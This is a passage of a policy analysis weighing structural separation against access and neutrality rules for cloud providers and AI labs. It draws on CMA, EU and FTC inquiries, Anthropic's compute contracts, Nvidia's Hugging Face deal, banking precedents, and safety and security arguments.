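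Cloud providers probably charge some markup, since the CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. But integration removes that markup only for a company's own models. Anthropic buys computing from separate companies, so it already pays whatever markup they charge. Splitting Google Cloud from Gemini could raise Gemini's costs without changing Anthropic's.

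### When cutting off a rival pays

Integration also changes what a cloud company gains by mistreating a customer. Suppose it earns 10 on each unit of computing it rents to a rival lab. When a customer uses the cloud company's own model instead, it earns 40, with 10 from computing and 30 from the model.

If a cloud company with its own AI model stops supplying a lab that buys 100 units of computing, and the lab cannot find computing elsewhere, the company loses 1,000. Each unit of the lab's demand that moves to the company's model brings in 40, so 25 units would make up the loss. The company therefore profits from cutting off the lab if more than a quarter of the lab's demand moves to its model. A cloud company without a model would lose the same 1,000 and have no model sales to offset it.

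Owning shares in the lab would raise the threshold. If those shares earned the cloud company 5 per unit, it would lose 15 on each unit by cutting off the lab and would need more than three-eighths of the customers to switch. This is one reason Google's possible stake in Anthropic could protect Anthropic. A shortage of computing would lower the threshold. If the cloud company could rent the freed capacity to someone else for the same profit, cutting off the lab would cost it nothing, and even a few switching customers would make it worthwhile.

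Competition between clouds reduces both a cloud company's incentive to refuse service to rival labs and the double markup that separation could cause. If a lab can easily move to another cloud, it keeps its customers, and the company that refused to serve it loses business. It is therefore hard to argue both that separation would cause serious double markups and that clouds are too competitive for foreclosure to matter.

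### Common carrier rules for the cloud

People who accept the foreclosure argument can still prefer an access rule to separation. English courts have required innkeepers to accept travellers without unfair discrimination since at least the fourteenth century, and US law later placed similar duties on railroads and telephone companies. Under full utility regulation, a regulator also sets or approves prices.

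Under a common carrier rule, Google Cloud would have to offer Anthropic the same price, delivery dates and reliability as it gave the Gemini team. When new chips were scarce, it would have to allocate them by a neutral method, such as a queue. Google would still keep any benefits of designing its chips and models together.

One difficulty is deciding which customers are alike. A lab that reserves a hundred thousand chips for several years is in a different position from a start-up that wants ten for a week, and a discount for the lab may reflect the lower cost of serving it. The only good comparison for Anthropic might be Google's own model builders, who don't buy computing on the open market.

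Equal prices can also put competitors at a disadvantage. If Google charged everyone $50 for computing that cost it $20, the Gemini team's payment would stay within the company, while Anthropic's would be a real expense. Google could then sell Gemini at a price that Anthropic couldn't match without losing money. To prevent this, a regulator would need to control the price of computing as well as require equal prices, which would mean estimating the cost of equipment that changes every year or so.

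Price control would also strengthen the motive to discriminate, as William Baxter argued about AT&T. In the earlier example, if a regulator cut the profit on computing for outside labs from 10 to 5, the company would lose half as much by turning a lab away. Doing so would then be profitable once an eighth of the lab's customers switched.

### Vanderbilt's neutrality rule for models

Ramzanali's 2025 blueprint for the cloud combined neutrality with separation. In January 2026, he and Akhil Rajan, a doctoral and law student at Yale, proposed a neutrality rule one layer higher, between AI models and the applications that developers build on them. They compare it to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

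Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

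The sample law would ban "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers of a model. It borrows from the Communications Act of 1934 and covers price, speed, limits on use, reliability and access to new versions. The ban would apply to a provider's own products and to companies it had invested in or formed partnerships with. A provider also could not:

- bundle a model with a product that the model doesn't need;
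- favour its own affiliates when computing is scarce;
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once;
- use an application's private business data to compete with it;
- make access depend on any of these practices.

Providers would have to publish all their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and setting priorities. They could still charge more for faster service, if the tiers were open to everyone and not unreasonable. Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass the rule, because they expect an FTC regulation to end up in court and voluntary promises to be weak.

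According to them, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under this rule. Whether that would be a good result is debatable. Anthropic had a plausible reason not to supply a company that its main competitor was about to buy, and Windsurf could offer other companies' models. But a start-up that is cut off can lose many of its users before it can adapt, and that risk might discourage people from founding one.

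The sample text would not settle the dispute between clouds and labs, because its general ban protects customers of AI models but not customers who rent chips. Its definition of a foundation model includes any AI component, of any size, that uses computational or statistical techniques to produce outputs from inputs, so it could cover a spam filter. One exception also seems to contain a drafting error, because it states that the law does not *require* providers to protect against fraud, when it was presumably meant to let them do so.

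### Britain's cloud investigation

The CMA's 2025 inquiry provides the most detailed recent evidence on how the large cloud companies treat customers and rivals. In 2024, AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, partly because of fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and the CMA calculated that a 5% overcharge would cost them about £500 million.

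The CMA's clearest example of one company disadvantaging rivals at another layer concerned Microsoft's ordinary business software. AWS and Google need licences for products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server so that their cloud customers can use them. Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some products than it charged some of its own cloud customers. The CMA concluded that these practices were weakening competition from AWS and Google. This is good evidence that a hyperscaler will act on a conflict of interest, although the rivals harmed were two of the largest companies in the world.

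The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers and played only a limited part in customers' choice of provider, though it expected both to change. It also found that committed-spend discounts and cloud credits were not harming competition at the time.

UK law allowed the CMA to order companies to sell businesses after its cloud investigation, but it did not order any sale. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to impose rules written for each company. In March 2026 the board decided not to open strategic market status investigations into their cloud services, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called a surprise.

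AWS and Microsoft offered to waive egress fees for UK customers switching providers, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to build direct connections between their clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). These promises are not binding, as Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* points out. The CMA's board found no comparable progress on Microsoft's software licences and opened a strategic market status investigation into its business software in May.

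On 16 October 2026, the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft for that software. It also said in *Business software and cloud services* (2026) that AWS and Microsoft could do more to improve choice in cloud services. On 19 November, it asked cloud developers about software for controlling access to a system and software for running applications across many machines, both of which can make it difficult to move between clouds.

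### The Digital Markets Act and the Google rulings

The European Union's Digital Markets Act places a standard set of duties on large platforms it calls gatekeepers. On 18 November 2025, the European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing. Two examined whether AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers, and the third examined whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud services (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

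In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither meets the Act's usual numerical thresholds. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their long-standing lead, high switching costs and AI partnerships. It calls AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud, whereas a year earlier the CMA had found that their role was limited. If the Commission is right, a hyperscaler's links with AI labs now affect competition between clouds as well as between models.

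Designating AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would limit self-preferencing and require them to let customers move their data and connect to other services, according to Foo in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*. The companies would have six months to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission had a draft decision in October and planned to adopt it in November. Pritchard (2026) reported in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that the Commission had still not announced a decision by early December, when Reuters cited two unnamed sources who expected the designation to go ahead.

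The Act also allows structural remedies, including the sale of a business, but Article 18 requires the Commission to find first that a gatekeeper has systematically broken its duties and has kept or strengthened its position. Three findings of non-compliance within eight years count as systematic. Any remedy must also be proportionate and necessary. The Commission could therefore, in principle, use this power to separate AWS from Amazon's models, but probably not for years.

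US courts have also been reluctant to order break-ups. One federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and another ruled in 2025 that it had monopolized parts of the advertising technology market. The Justice Department asked for the sale of Google's Chrome browser in the first case and its advertising exchange in the second, but neither judge ordered a break-up. In the search case, the judge instead restricted exclusive deals and made Google share some data with competitors. Supporters of separation can still cite the AT&T break-up, but the Google rulings suggest that they will probably need new legislation.

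### Discrimination that is hard to detect

Supporters of separation answer that access rules work best against conduct that everyone can see. Windsurf, for example, knew at once that Anthropic had cut it off. Ramzanali and Rajan themselves warn that a provider could instead slow down a customer's service, which is harder to detect. A lab whose training run keeps stopping cannot easily tell whether the cause is bias, faulty chips or heavy demand, because only the cloud company can see how well it serves everyone else. The FTC's study of AI partnerships found that a hyperscaler had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a partner lab, but unlike the start-up, the FTC had legal power to demand information.

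Discrimination against rivals may be easier to detect in this market than on Amazon's shopping site, where Amazon competes with many small sellers. There are only a few frontier labs, and they have expert engineers, good lawyers and contracts worth billions of dollars. A regulator could require cloud companies to record delivery dates, prices and failures, and then compare the service Google gives Anthropic with the service it gives its own Gemini team. Published prices would also help.

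Chip design would be much harder to police. If Google builds its next chip around the calculations that Gemini uses most, Gemini will run faster on it than Claude will, even if both labs pay the same price and receive their chips on the same day. Defenders of integration regard this kind of joint design as the main technical benefit of common ownership. An access rule would have to either allow it, leaving Anthropic with a less suitable chip, or give a regulator a say in how Google designs its chips.

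## Where the two sides part: market power, financial risk, safety and security

The difficulty of policing favouritism matters only if suppliers are likely to practise it. The most detailed evidence is in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report that followed orders the agency issued in January 2024. The staff read internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic dating up to September 2024. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they redacted much of the published text, so the report is better evidence of what the contracts allowed than of how the companies used them.

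### What the FTC found

According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion. The labs promised to spend much of this money with their investors. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. The FTC's staff called this "circular spending". It reduced the investors' risk because part of each investment came back as cloud revenue. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

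Some contracts also limited the labs' dealings with others. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, so customers had one less reason to buy from the lab directly.

The cloud companies learned a great deal about the AI labs they partnered with. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another company described engineers working inside its partner as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. This is close to what Khan calls appropriation, except that the labs agreed to much of it in return for money, discounted computing and technical help. It is unclear how freely they agreed, since few other companies could have supplied computing and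 capital on that scale.

There is less evidence that anyone withheld computing from rivals. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. The FTC's staff thought the partner labs' heavy demand might have contributed. But a shortage would have the same effect even if the company did not want to hold start-ups back. The staff also did not know whether supply had since improved.

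Khan said in the FTC's press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Andrew Ferguson, who replaced her as chair that month, supported only part of the report, as the title of his statement indicates (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

### The contracts in 2026

OpenAI's ties to Microsoft have loosened since the FTC's study. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive position for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and it gave up that right in October. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but a week later it signed a $38 billion contract with AWS.

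Anthropic's contracts have become much larger. It has promised the three hyperscalers at least $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The total was $269 billion in Anthropic's first filing, before an amendment in November raised Google's minimum. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the same companies finance Anthropic.

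| Cloud company | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Contract ends | Recent and promised financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | About $10 billion of shares bought under a March 2026 agreement, and up to $20 billion more on conditions |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | About $5 billion of shares bought under an April 2026 agreement, $6.2 billion in older loans, and up to $15 billion more on conditions |
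| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | June 2033 | An existing shareholding |

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the computing. It can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, although it can cancel any capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. Cutting Anthropic off would probably be a breach, so the contracts protect it well against an outright refusal to supply. They protect it less against slightly worse service, because it would still owe the minimums if it moved its work elsewhere.

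The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Its minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of the value of all services that AWS customers had contracted for but not yet received at the end of September. Google and Amazon would also lose as shareholders if Anthropic did badly, which makes foreclosure less attractive. But Zinner reports that their stakes are capped at 14.99% for Google and 12% for Amazon, though each investor can waive its cap.

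Anthropic itself warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things that help them compete, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that either has happened.

Anthropic has reduced the risk by spreading its work across several clouds and four families of chips. The software for this took "years of significant investment", which a start-up could not easily match. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, although either side can end those contracts with 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is another supplier that competes with Anthropic.

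Anthropic also plans to lease data centres that outside partners will run for it, for $125.2 billion over five years. It has separately arranged to buy an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, from Google and other providers. Anthropic could therefore move some of its work out of Google's cloud and still depend on Google's chips.

Delivery records could show whether these ties harm rivals. If Anthropic waited longer than the Gemini team during a shortage, for orders of similar size and date, that would be direct evidence of foreclosure. If both waited equally long, the shortage would be a better explanation. Innocent delays do happen. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

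### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's position is different because it dominates the market for AI graphics processors and supplies all the main cloud providers. Its CUDA software, which developers use to program the chips, works only with Nvidia hardware. A developer who switches to another company's chips has to rewrite any code that interacts directly with the hardware.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download AI models, for about $12.93 billion (Law360, *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*). Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia could, for instance, make models that run best on its own chips easier to find. *Reuters Says DOJ Asks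 How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia has promised Hugging Face will work with other chip and cloud companies.

The Justice Department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider business for years, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting, says officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia licenses. It adds that an investigation is not proof of wrongdoing. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

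A rule separating clouds from models would not address either concern. Existing merger law could block the Hugging Face purchase, and antitrust law already covers forcing customers to buy one product to get another. The bans on cross-investment that AI Now and Jayapal proposed would probably cover Nvidia's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nvidia's market power may be weakening. Google designs processors with Broadcom, Amazon has Trainium, and AMD has signed contracts worth billions of dollars with labs and cloud companies. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so Nvidia's CUDA software doesn't lock in a lab that can afford to rewrite its own software. But Google and Amazon are vertically integrated, and their success supports Narechania and Sitaraman's worry that forcing cloud companies to give up chip design would mainly help Nvidia.

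### Do the reasons for splitting banks apply?

Jayapal's plan can be compared to Glass–Steagall, but some of the reasons for splitting banks fit AI much better than others. Protecting insured deposits fits worst, because no AI company holds any. If Google loses money on Gemini, its shareholders bear the loss, and its bondholders know that the government hasn't guaranteed their bonds.

Contagion, the spread of losses from one company to others, is a more serious concern. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this makes trouble more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related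 bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion.

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show how losses could compound. If Anthropic couldn't pay its bills, AWS would lose revenue, and Amazon's shares in Anthropic and loans to it would lose value at the same time. Amazon could reuse the data centres if Anthropic alone were in trouble, but it might struggle to find another customer if demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

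This does not look imminent for Anthropic. At the end of September, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations due over the following year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The longer term is less certain because its obligations total $900.9 billion, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave at short notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

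Separate ownership would remove only part of this risk. A ban on cross-shareholdings would stop Amazon from losing as both supplier and investor. But an independent AWS would still lose revenue if Anthropic couldn't pay, and it would no longer have Amazon's retail profits to fall back on. The bonds, leases and guarantees that worry the Bank of England would also remain. Limits on how much a supplier may lend to its customers, or a duty to disclose such deals, would address the problem more directly. The case for separation on these grounds would be stronger if a supplier had kept an unsound lab going to protect its sales, but there is no public evidence of that so far.

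The history of Glass–Steagall doesn't settle whether separation prevents crises. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Vanity Fair* in 2009 that repeal had contributed indirectly to the 2008 crisis by bringing the risk-taking culture of investment banks into ordinary banking. Bill Clinton, who had signed the repeal, said in 2008 that it had nothing to do with the crisis and had helped by making it easier for Bank of America to rescue the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the best-known failures, were investment banks that had not merged with large deposit-taking banks, which also weakens the case against repeal. Citigroup, which did combine the two businesses and needed a government rescue, fits Stiglitz's argument better, although this doesn't prove that the combination caused its mortgage losses.

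Banks and AI companies are most alike in their conflicts of interest. Amazon lends to Anthropic and competes with it, much like the bank with a copper business in Khan's example. Amazon can also choose to deduct repayments on its older loans from certain payments it owes Anthropic. The separation of banking from commerce is therefore a better precedent for AI than Glass–Steagall. But a conflict of interest only shows a motive for abuse, not that abuse occurred, and the evidence for the charges against banks in the 1930s was poor.

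Banking law also has a clearer starting point, because taking deposits is a definite legal activity that requires a charter. Even so, the Volcker Rule proved hard to apply, and the line between AI infrastructure and AI models is even less settled. Under Jayapal's framework, it is unclear whether Anthropic's leased data centres would count as infrastructure it owned. If leasing were allowed, a company could get round the rule by renting everything on very long contracts. If leasing were banned, Anthropic would have to drop its plan.

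### Safety and national security

Supporters of separation argue that it would make AI more resilient and spread power more widely. But even Khan concedes that separation would do little about the risk of relying on a few cloud companies. The Bank of England has a similar concern about financial companies that rely on the same technologies and providers. Rules that make it easier to switch clouds or use several at once would reduce this dependence more than separation would.

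The argument about power is stronger. If one company controls the chips, the data centres and the best models, a government or customer that falls out with it has few alternatives. Wu's principle is based on this worry, but it also requires government to keep its distance from the industry. It therefore conflicts with the public ownership in Sanders's bill, which would shift power from the companies' owners to the government.

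Independent cloud companies might also act as a check on AI developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies keep records of large training runs, verify what customers tell regulators and help enforce the rules by cutting off customers who break them. A cloud company with its own lab would have to inspect itself, and might be tempted to treat rival labs more harshly. Independence would remove that conflict, but the company would still be reluctant to cut off a customer that had promised it $110 billion.

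Whoever owns the clouds, such checks would also miss anyone who runs models on their own computers. The Bank of England points out that when developers publish the trained model itself, as they do with open-weight models, people can download it and remove the safeguards.

The main safety argument against having more competitors is that they might race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The model is very simple, and it assumes the winner gains an enormous advantage.

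This argument against separation depends on whether separation would add labs. Splitting Google would not, because Gemini already competes with Claude and ChatGPT. The race would become more crowded only if separation let new companies in, as its supporters hope. In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. That result favours separation, because the partnerships that the FTC studied gave this kind of information to cloud companies that were building their own models.

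In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed a related worry that the last stage of development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AI more capable than people before OpenAI did. A rule separating clouds from models would not forbid this, but Jayapal's ban on cross-shareholdings and shared executive boards might make it harder in practice for two labs to combine their work.

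Separation could also weaken security. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) advised labs to keep copies of their models on a few closely controlled systems and to limit how many people have access. Google can keep Gemini within one company, but if it sold its cloud business, a second company's staff and systems would be involved in running the model. That is a real disadvantage, although Anthropic and OpenAI already run their models on other companies' clouds. A good test would be to compare how often labs that rent their computing and integrated labs suffer thefts or serious breaches, but companies may not disclose enough to make the comparison.

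Opponents of break-ups often point to China. When the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell Chrome, Google argued in April 2025 that the government's plan would hold back American innovation during a race with China. Khan had argued the opposite two months earlier in her essay on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's success shows that a newcomer can challenge much richer companies, but not that a divided Google would build better models than the current company does.

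Patenting rose after the Bell break-up, which gives Khan's argument some support, but the full increase took years, and AT&T had no foreign competitor as close behind as the Chinese labs are now. How much separation would harm the United States therefore depends a good deal on how the country handled the transition, for which Sanders's bill would allow only 90 days.
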